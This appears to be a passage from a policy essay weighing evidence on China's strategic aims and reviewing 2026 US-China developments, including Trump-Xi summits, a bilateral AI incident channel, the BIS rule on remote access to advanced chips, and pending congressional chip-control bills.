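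A view between the two camps may fit the texts better than either. Another article in China Leadership Monitor argues that Beijing wants to revise the liberal political foundations of the American-led order while keeping the parts that benefit it. If that is right, China wants to change some rules and preserve others, much as Oriana Skylar Mastro found. The article treats whether Beijing would accept the burdens of leading such an order as an open question.

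### Old claims and larger risks

The best evidence that China's aims are limited is its conduct rather than its speeches. Kang and colleagues point out that China gave up more than 500 square kilometres and the peak of Mount Baekdu to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000 and has shown no sign of wanting to reopen them. It does not claim the almost four million square kilometres that the Qing ruled in what are now Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. In 1957, they write, it removed two of the eleven dashes that an earlier government had used to mark its claims in the South China Sea.

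Giving up land is harder than making a speech, so it is better evidence of a country's intentions. But Beijing made these concessions when it was much weaker than it is now and needed friends, or at least quiet borders. That makes them weak evidence on the disputed question of whether a country's aims grow with its power.

The claim to Taiwan may also be less constant than the authors suggest. They quote the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang, who wrote in 1895 that Taiwan could not be ceded, and Mao, who said in 1958 that the party would never compromise on it. But in 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the party would help Koreans win independence from Japan and that the same applied to Taiwan. If the party's position changed once, it could change again in either direction, although 80 years of consistency since then make a softer position unlikely.

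In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu replied to the study. Roy thinks China's claims have grown recently, though only modestly and most clearly in Bhutan. He thinks they had little room to grow because China inherited enormous claims from its imperial past. China could do little about most of them when it was poor, but under Xi it has built bases on artificial islands, harassed foreign ships, sent government vessels to the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands and put more military pressure on Taiwan.

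Ghiselli and Hall make a similar point in their letter, in a passage that Ghiselli (2026) also published separately. They write that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown. They also think the article overlooks China's open clashes with its neighbours.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 and would count a failed war as a loss of 150. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking beats leaving things alone only if

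100*p* > 150(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 60 percent. If a military build-up raises *p* from 20 to 70 percent, a government whose wishes have not changed at all will go from patience to war. Greater boldness would then be a result of greater strength, and Kang and colleagues could be right about Beijing's aims but wrong to call the American build-up unnecessary. They could answer that American forces also affect the 150, because a government that feels its rule is under threat may fear a failed war less than the permanent loss of Taiwan.

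China's leaders apparently see their record in much the same way. According to Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor*, they believe their basic goals are unchanged and only their methods have adapted to American policy. The articles therefore differ less over goals than their titles suggest, and more over methods. Roy adds that inward-looking aims can lead to aggression. Mao sent troops to Korea in 1950 partly because he feared his new regime could not survive an American ally on its border, and Beijing punished Australia's exporters after Canberra asked for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

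Roy worries that Beijing will use its military and economic power to gain a veto over its neighbours' policies, though most of them are not in danger of conquest. Such a veto is close to what Colby means by regional hegemony. Kang, Wong and Chan replied to this kind of worry in *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, a January 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations, where they wrote that East Asian states show no particular fear of China. Ghiselli and Hall say that many of these governments are no longer so relaxed. Outsiders could judge how worried these governments are more easily than they can judge what Xi thinks, for instance by looking at defence budgets and new agreements with Washington.

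Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, writing in Pearls and Irritations, asks what evidence would persuade people who believe that China wants to dominate. Almost anything can confirm that belief, including Chinese anger at American deployments. The question is fair to ask of both camps. Kang and colleagues should concede a good deal if China reopened the dispute over its land border with Vietnam or claimed territory that no earlier Chinese government had claimed. The hawks should do the same if China kept growing stronger and still accepted a compromise in the South China Sea.

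### What American officials concluded

The American government published three relevant documents during the scholarly debate. In December 2025 the Pentagon sent Congress *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), its latest annual report on Chinese forces. The report's preface restates the aim of the National Security Strategy, which the White House had issued shortly before. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) released the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment.

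| Document | Beijing's aims | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | No judgement in the aim that the Pentagon restates: to stop any country in the region being able "to dominate us or our allies" | No date attached to that aim |
| Pentagon report, December 2025 | To "displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation"; to make Taiwan unify through pressure, or by force | "Able to fight and win a war on Taiwan" by the end of 2027; national rejuvenation by 2049 |
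| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Unification with Taiwan, preferably "without the use of force, if possible" | No current plan to invade in 2027 and no "fixed timeline"; unification required for national rejuvenation by 2049 |

The last two documents can both be right, although many readers thought they contradicted each other. The Star wrote in *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) that the intelligence agencies appeared to walk back the Pentagon's projection. But Pentagon officials had written about what China's forces should be able to do by the end of 2027, while the agencies wrote about what China's leaders plan to do that year. If 2027 passes without an invasion, that will support the agencies' judgement without refuting the Pentagon's.

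The agencies also gave a reason for Chinese caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their assessment that Chinese officials recognise a landing on Taiwan would "carry a high risk of failure". In terms of the calculation above, the agencies think Beijing still puts *p* too low to attack. That is reassuring for now, but the caution may not last if Beijing's estimate rises. It is also hard to tell from this caution whether Beijing wants peace or is waiting for better odds.

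Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the assessment is. The Star noted that the public version did not explain its reasoning. Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the judgement about 2027 was faulty. A reviewer in The National Interest (2026) thought the assessment was sharper than the administration's two strategy documents but complained about its hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

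The Pentagon report is less consistent. In the preface, officials describe relations with China as "stronger than they have been in many years" and say that China's military focus is currently the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. One page later, in the summary, they write that Beijing aims to take America's place in the world. They also call it "logical" that China's military reach will become worldwide as the country grows richer. This is Mearsheimer's reasoning, which does not depend on evidence about intentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) observed that recent editions had stressed the looming challenge of China's build-up, whereas this one highlighted Trump's efforts to stabilise relations.

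Both documents came out while Trump was preparing to meet Xi, which gave officials a reason to soften their language. Readers who discount the *People's Daily* because the party has a purpose in publishing it have reason to read American documents with some of the same suspicion. The agencies' judgement on 2027 is less exposed to politics than the Pentagon's preface, because career analysts would bear the embarrassment of a mistake, but neither is free of political influence.

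Pentagon analysts argue that Beijing has moved from deterring Taiwanese independence to compelling unification, partly because high-profile statements in 2024 and 2025, including the government's work report of March 2025, left out the phrase "peaceful unification". But the analysts also write that only one work report in the last five years has included the phrase, so its absence in 2025 was not new. Beijing's Taiwan office later said that peaceful unification was still the basic policy. China's large military exercises around the island, which the analysts also cite, are much better evidence of growing pressure than the missing phrase.

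Kang and colleagues mostly agree with the Pentagon about what Beijing says it cares about most. Both list party rule, economic development and sovereignty, but the Pentagon describes the last as "defending and expanding" China's claims. It says that Chinese leaders have extended the term "core interest" to the South China Sea, the Senkaku Islands and the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. China claimed all three long before, so the new label may not reflect new aims. But a government that calls a dispute a core interest is saying that it will not bargain over it, which leaves less room for the compromises that Kang and colleagues expect at sea.

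### How far Americans agree about the threat

The Pentagon reports that Beijing believes there is a bipartisan consensus in Washington to contain China's rise. Many Americans believe this too. Lin and Ralston (2026) tested this belief in *The Elusive Consensus*, using surveys from December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls. They surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts included 255 senior officials from the administrations of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump's first term, and 231 think-tank researchers. Most of the others were academics.

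Respondents in all four groups used a scale from 0 to 6 to rate whether the Belt and Road was a threat to American interests. The policymakers' average was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the other three groups, who were mostly close to neutral. Republicans saw more threat than Democrats in every group. The gap was largest among policymakers, at 1.05 points, compared with 0.28 among the public.

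Threat ratings also varied with professional background. Among think-tank researchers, self-described security experts rated the threat about half a point higher than the rest. Experts on East Asia rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Lin and Ralston suggest that security experts tend to interpret China in light of past European wars, while regional experts may focus on local detail and miss the larger effects. This pattern resembles McCourt's finding about experts' careers, and neither shows which group is right.

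The survey also included an experiment. Respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said at a press conference that worries about the programme in Africa were overstated. Lin and Ralston then randomly gave them one of three reasons, or none.

| Wang's reason | Who felt less threatened | Who felt more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Think-tank researchers, by 0.50 points | No group that stood out |
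| The programme benefits everyone, and America could join | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts, by about 0.5 points | No group that stood out |
| America invests in Africa too, so it is only fair to let China do so | No group that stood out | Policymakers and the public, by about 0.23 points |

Debt relief is a costly signal of the kind that theorists such as Andrew Kydd recommend, because China loses money by giving it. The message about debt relief reassured the think-tank researchers, which is some evidence against the view that they only repeat one another. None of the three messages reassured policymakers as a group, which is discouraging for Beijing because it has the most to gain from changing their minds.

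The appeal to fairness may have backfired because it is a claim to equal rank. If Americans do not regard China as an equal, a demand for the same rights sounds like a demand for more than China's share. Chinese officials often use the argument, including in trade talks and in defence of their bases in the South China Sea, so they may be alarming the people they want to reassure. A hawk could reply that the audience understood the message correctly, because wanting the same rights as a superpower means wanting to be a superpower.

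One of the smaller effects could easily be due to chance, because three messages and four groups make a dozen comparisons even before counting the subgroups. Respondents also only read about debt relief in a survey, while a president deciding whether to believe Xi would have secret intelligence, advisers and a much longer history to consider.

A greater limitation is that Lin and Ralston's questions were about the Belt and Road. They chose it because it combines trade, security and influence, but a person could be relaxed about a railway in Kenya and very worried about missiles near Taiwan or chips for the Chinese army. Their survey is strong evidence that Americans disagreed about the programme, but weaker evidence that they disagreed about China in general. Cerny and Truex's later survey, in which experts split over whether engagement had failed, makes the broader conclusion more plausible.

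The data are also four years old. Since December 2022, Americans have seen a Chinese balloon cross their country, DeepSeek succeed, China restrict rare-earth exports and their own president praise Xi. The policymakers in the sample had served in earlier administrations, so they may not resemble the officials now in charge.

Lin and Ralston also warn against certainty, citing Jeffrey Friedman's research on national security officials. When these officials thought statements had a 90 percent chance of being true, the statements were true only 58 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. This is a good reason to distrust a policy that works only if one reading of Beijing's intentions is correct. It is not a reason to think that China is harmless, because officials who are sure of its good intentions would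 presumably be overconfident too.

Public opinion has since softened. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 33 percent of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier. In October 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published a poll titled "Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition", which Lin and Ralston cite as a sign that the public is warming to cooperation. They think the consensus was overstated even before this change. The polls offer little evidence about why opinion moved, and people may have grown tired of tariffs and higher prices without changing their minds about what Beijing wants.

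## Three summits and tighter chip controls in 2026

In 2026 Trump and Xi grew friendlier, but most of the technology restrictions between their countries stayed in place or tightened. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, and by early December Congress was close to passing three more restrictions.

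### What the presidents agreed about AI

The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Trump avoided a confrontation over AI both in Beijing, where Xi raised the Thucydides Trap, and in Washington. The main agreement on AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed in New York, came in September. After Xi's three-day visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry also listed a dialogue on AI risks among the visit's results.

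The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it would help if an AI agent from a company in one country broke into computers in the other, because officials could explain the accident before anyone took it for an attack. Governments that deeply distrust each other can still want such a channel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on competing for decades. The channel is therefore weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, since a government that planned to dominate Asia would also want to avoid an accidental war.

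To get this far, Beijing dropped its earlier demand that the US remove its chip controls. At AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials had tied progress on safety to that demand, former Biden officials say in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, attended the New York talks and said nobody raised the controls there. He added that the American side had also taken national security controls "off the table" in the trade talks.

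Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing has become more confident that China can make its own chips. If so, Beijing's silence is a sign that it needs American chips less, but is little evidence of whether it trusts Washington more. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks neither government could admit to progress on chips, because powerful groups at home would call it a concession.

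Bessent and He had a longer agenda for Shenzhen, including safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models. The presidents met there on 19 November and agreed to write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Their public statements about AI were general and did not quite match. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought AI safety talks had become less likely because Beijing could see officials in Washington fighting each other and did not know whom to talk to.

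The two governments also had not completed the trade deal Trump spoke of, in which each side would cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. They had extended the Busan truce only to 10 January 2027. In early December Trump said that Xi would come to the G20 summit near Miami, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit takes place on 14 and 15 December, and Enikos' *G20* reports that the two presidents will probably meet separately there, their fourth meeting of the year.

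### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in another country. The October 2023 rule did not specify whether its limits covered a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

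The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule against this practice, on 15 November. It filed the rule for public inspection the next day and put it into force on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The rule contains two main restrictions.

One restriction depends on who uses the chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows that a data centre there will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. A data centre that already owns the chips also needs a licence if it later starts to supply such companies on a large scale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

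The limit is 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it counts all the chips that these customers use at one data centre, or at several that share their work over a network. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would take about 19 months to do the estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations needed to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train a leading model on rented chips without a licence. It is also less than half of what companies could have exported without a licence under the diffusion rule's exception for small orders, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

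The limit hinders training models more than running them. A company could in principle answer its users' questions on a few hundred chips from each of twenty unconnected providers, because those chips do not have to keep exchanging results.

The other restriction depends on where the chips go. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. It also formally removed Biden's diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department had criticised for giving friendly countries second-tier status, although the new rule treats five of them similarly.

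BIS exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Chinese companies can also keep renting chips in data centres in the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). These exceptions suggest officials were more worried about advanced AI models than about Chinese commerce in general.

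In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced models could help to design weapons and coordinate cyber-espionage. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put more weight on the American lead. In the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

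The legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised companies that supplying computing power was not an export under its rules, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS now says that its existing rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That claim is hard to reconcile with its 2023 request to cloud companies for ideas on how to deal with remote use, and a data-centre owner could raise this history in court.

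### "Two different views"

BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, thought the wording meant that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to issue the rule, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026). Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jamieson Greer had wanted tighter limits, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued for looser ones.

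The immediate quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bessent said on television that four departments and agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen", meaning only Lutnick's department could list it. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump conceded Lutnick might have delayed the listing, but said acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China".

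Asked about the split on 16 November, Trump said there were "two different views". One was that "you don't want to insult China", and the other was to get "down and dirty" and do what was necessary. He said nobody could say either view was wrong or right.

Trump was describing a disagreement about how Beijing would react, not about what it wants. Beijing might retaliate against the listing of Megaspeed whether its aims were limited or it wanted to dominate Asia. Bessent and Lutnick could therefore agree about Chinese intentions and still disagree about the listing.

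Even Bessent's position was mild by the standards of 2022. Burris reports in *Trump Cabinet brawl* that Bessent said China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H-100s" and called chips up to the H100 "not a technological advantage". The H100 has more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) at which Biden's officials began to require a licence. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

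These remarks resemble the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022. The Trump administration was therefore apparently aiming for a smaller lead than the Biden administration had sought, even though it tightened enforcement in November.

The president's language about the race was more dramatic than this policy. At the United Nations in September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". Trump uses "superintelligence" as his ordinary word for AI, and an executive order requires officials to do the same, so he may have meant less than the remark suggests. Anyone who meant it in Aschenbrenner's sense would be unlikely to offer a rival better chips on a timetable, unless they expected the race to be over by then.

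Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been a prominent opponent of chip controls.

Huang said he never believed she was a spy, that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and that it never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that he accepted under questioning on 1 December that some chips had reached China anyway. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

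The affair changed the politics of chip controls much more than the evidence about Beijing. If the suspicions are correct, China wanted restricted chips badly enough to spy for them, which most people in the dispute already believed. But the suspicions made it awkward for anyone in Washington to repeat Nvidia's arguments.

### What Congress was about to pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November and take over in January. This makes little difference to the direction of chip policy, because the main bills have supporters in both parties, but it gives Republican leaders a reason to settle their terms before January.

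By 4 December the three bills were not yet law, but the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put them into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

| Bill | What it would do | What opponents say |
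|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Huawei would get a protected home market |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or stock of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Tracking is untested and may not work |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines, then restrict their companies' sales if they refuse | China would develop its own machines faster |

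An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected to the Chip Security Act because it doubted that tracking chips was feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection at the end of November, when it announced that some of its foreign customers would have to use software that can locate its chips.

The MATCH Act is the most ambitious of the three because it reaches companies outside the United States. The Senate version gives American officials 150 days to persuade allies, which can be extended by up to 90 days. It covers immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and are a generation older than the ones China already cannot buy. Sponsors softened one part of the bill in December, and the final text would let ASML repair restricted machines that its Chinese customers already own if it gets permission.

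The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he was focused on making sure it did not pass, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The Dutch have a large commercial interest at stake, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales to come from China this year, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. The Dutch prime minister plans to raise the bill with Trump in Miami.

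Some of Trump's supporters also oppose the MATCH Act. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a post in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, argues that Trump already has enough leverage and that a deadline set by Congress would limit what he can offer. It points out that the Dutch took over the licensing of two ASML machines in 2024, after Washington had begun to require licences for them, and that this didn't take an act of Congress. A supporter of the bill could answer that the Dutch would agree to more if they knew that US controls would otherwise follow automatically.

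The same disagreement applies to bargaining with Beijing. In 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China and suspended the rule on subsidiaries without asking Congress. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress could block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales, so Xi would have less to gain from Trump's goodwill. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales is a modest example of the hostile laws David McCourt worries about, but Congress could renew it.

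### Beijing's answer and its own controls

On 16 October, a month before the American rule, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. Foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps, and already published technology would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

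Washington restricted remote use of chips because Chinese companies can train models on rented chips just as well as on chips they own. By contrast, Beijing's draft would leave remote use of Chinese models open, presumably because foreigners who use a model through an app become customers without getting the technology. The draft also bears on whether Chinese openness is only a tactic for catching up. Its exemption for published models suggests that Beijing does not yet consider them too dangerous to share, but it would also allow officials to restrict them later.

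Beijing's first reaction to the November rule was angry but limited. The foreign ministry said Washington had gone against "the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures", and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. A day later Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking office.

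A Bloomberg report in The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly. They presented the November rule as closing a gap in old restrictions. Beijing had some reason to accept that description in public, because calling the rule a new restriction would have created pressure to retaliate.

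The MATCH Act would be harder for Beijing to ignore. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit called it "a pretty big red line". Triolo expects China to answer any new controls with wider restrictions on rare earths and the equipment for processing them. The threat is credible because Beijing responded this way to the rule on subsidiaries in 2025, after ten days.

### What the controls had done by late 2026

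The H200 gives the clearest evidence of whether Beijing would accept American chips. Beijing resisted imports at first, then let a few companies buy limited quantities, and the delay contributed to a $400 million charge for Nvidia's unsold stock. In the three months to October, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China, far more than the roughly $60 million from H20s under the 2025 licences. But Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

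Opponents of the sales had predicted the limits on purchases. The limits weaken the case made by Huang and David Sacks, who hoped Chinese companies would be free to keep using Nvidia's chips. The $2.4 billion shows that many Chinese buyers still wanted those chips when they could get them.

Outside researchers have also estimated China's chip supply. The figures in The Korea Times come from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. The research group Epoch AI published its comparison in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that wrote *The H20 Problem*, supplied the forecasts in The Business Times.

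| Quantity | Estimate | Who made it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market | 34 percent in 2025, 21 percent in 2026 | TrendForce | Projection for the whole of 2026 |
| Computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | About 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | Epoch AI | Comparison of one large site in each country |
| Share of China's advanced compute that companies rent abroad | Nearly a third by the end of 2027 | Institute for Progress | Forecast from before the November rule |
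| Share that comes from smuggled chips | 7 percent by the end of 2027 | Institute for Progress | Same forecast |

Neither newspaper explains how the researchers reached their figures, so it is best to treat them as rough. TrendForce's figures give Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, nearly 80 percent of their home market. But that share would rise whenever Nvidia sold less in China, even if Chinese suppliers made no more chips. So the estimate is good evidence that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's in China, but weak evidence that China has enough chips.

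Epoch AI's comparison suggests that it does not. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two data centres cannot measure the gap between the countries, since China may spread its chips over more, smaller sites. But Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, so the choice of site alone cannot easily explain a 14-fold gap.

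If the Institute for Progress is right, rented and smuggled chips together would have supplied about two-fifths of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The November rule could then deprive China of up to a third of the advanced compute it would otherwise have had. The loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may approve some licences, some companies will move their work to US data centres, and others will turn to smugglers. The institute favours tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the gap was large.

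Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after BIS filed it, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 percent and 6.8 percent respectively, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent. These movements give some support both to critics who say controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and to defenders who say controls slow Chinese AI.

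### How each camp would read the year

A structural theorist such as Mearsheimer would say that 2026 went much as expected. The two presidents were on unusually good terms but did not loosen the limits on the best chips, and politicians from both US parties wanted to tighten them. Beijing did not want to depend on a rival even when the rival was willing to sell. The H200 is harder for this view to explain, because a state that cared mainly about relative power would not have approved its sale so soon after banning the much weaker H20.

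Someone who puts more weight on leaders' choices would point out that much depended on a few people. Lutnick's department held up the listing of Megaspeed for months, and Bessent, helped by a scandal at one company, won the argument over remote access hours before leaving for Asia. With a different commerce secretary, the rule might well have come a year earlier. But none of these officials proposed selling China the most advanced chips, so their disagreement affected the timing and strictness of the controls more than whether there would be any.

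Beijing's negotiators stopped asking for relief from chip controls while Chinese industry worked to make the controls irrelevant. Doshi could read this as the same patience he says China showed after 1989. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks Beijing's priority is now to end the country's reliance on American technology within two to three years. But a government that only feared being cut off would make the same plan, so this is weak support for Doshi's view that China wants to be the leading power.

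The events of 2026 gave less support to Brands and Beckley's forecast. China responded to a new technology restriction by protesting and inviting further talks, which does not look like the behavior of a power in a hurry. Brands and Beckley could reply that their forecast concerns the late 2020s, and that losing access to rented chips gives Beijing another reason to think its time is short.

Colby would probably judge the year by the military balance around Taiwan, which no summit communiqué changed. He too says that Washington does not want to strangle China, so he could welcome the friendlier tone and still support keeping advanced computing from Chinese forces.

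Friedberg and Pottinger would point out that the party agreed to talk about AI risks without giving up anything that supports its rule. They would regard the summits as useful to Xi because the meetings encouraged Trump to delay action against companies such as Megaspeed. The September agreement is a small problem for their view, because Beijing had refused to separate AI safety from chip controls in 2024 and then did so in 2026 without any relief from the controls in return. That is hard to describe as exploiting American weakness.

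Economic hawks could find support for opposite policies. According to US officials, China had bought fewer American farm goods than it had promised, which suggests to some that only pressure works. Others could point to the $2.4 billion in chip sales that the United States may now lose. Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, who both work on trade for the same president, took different sides.
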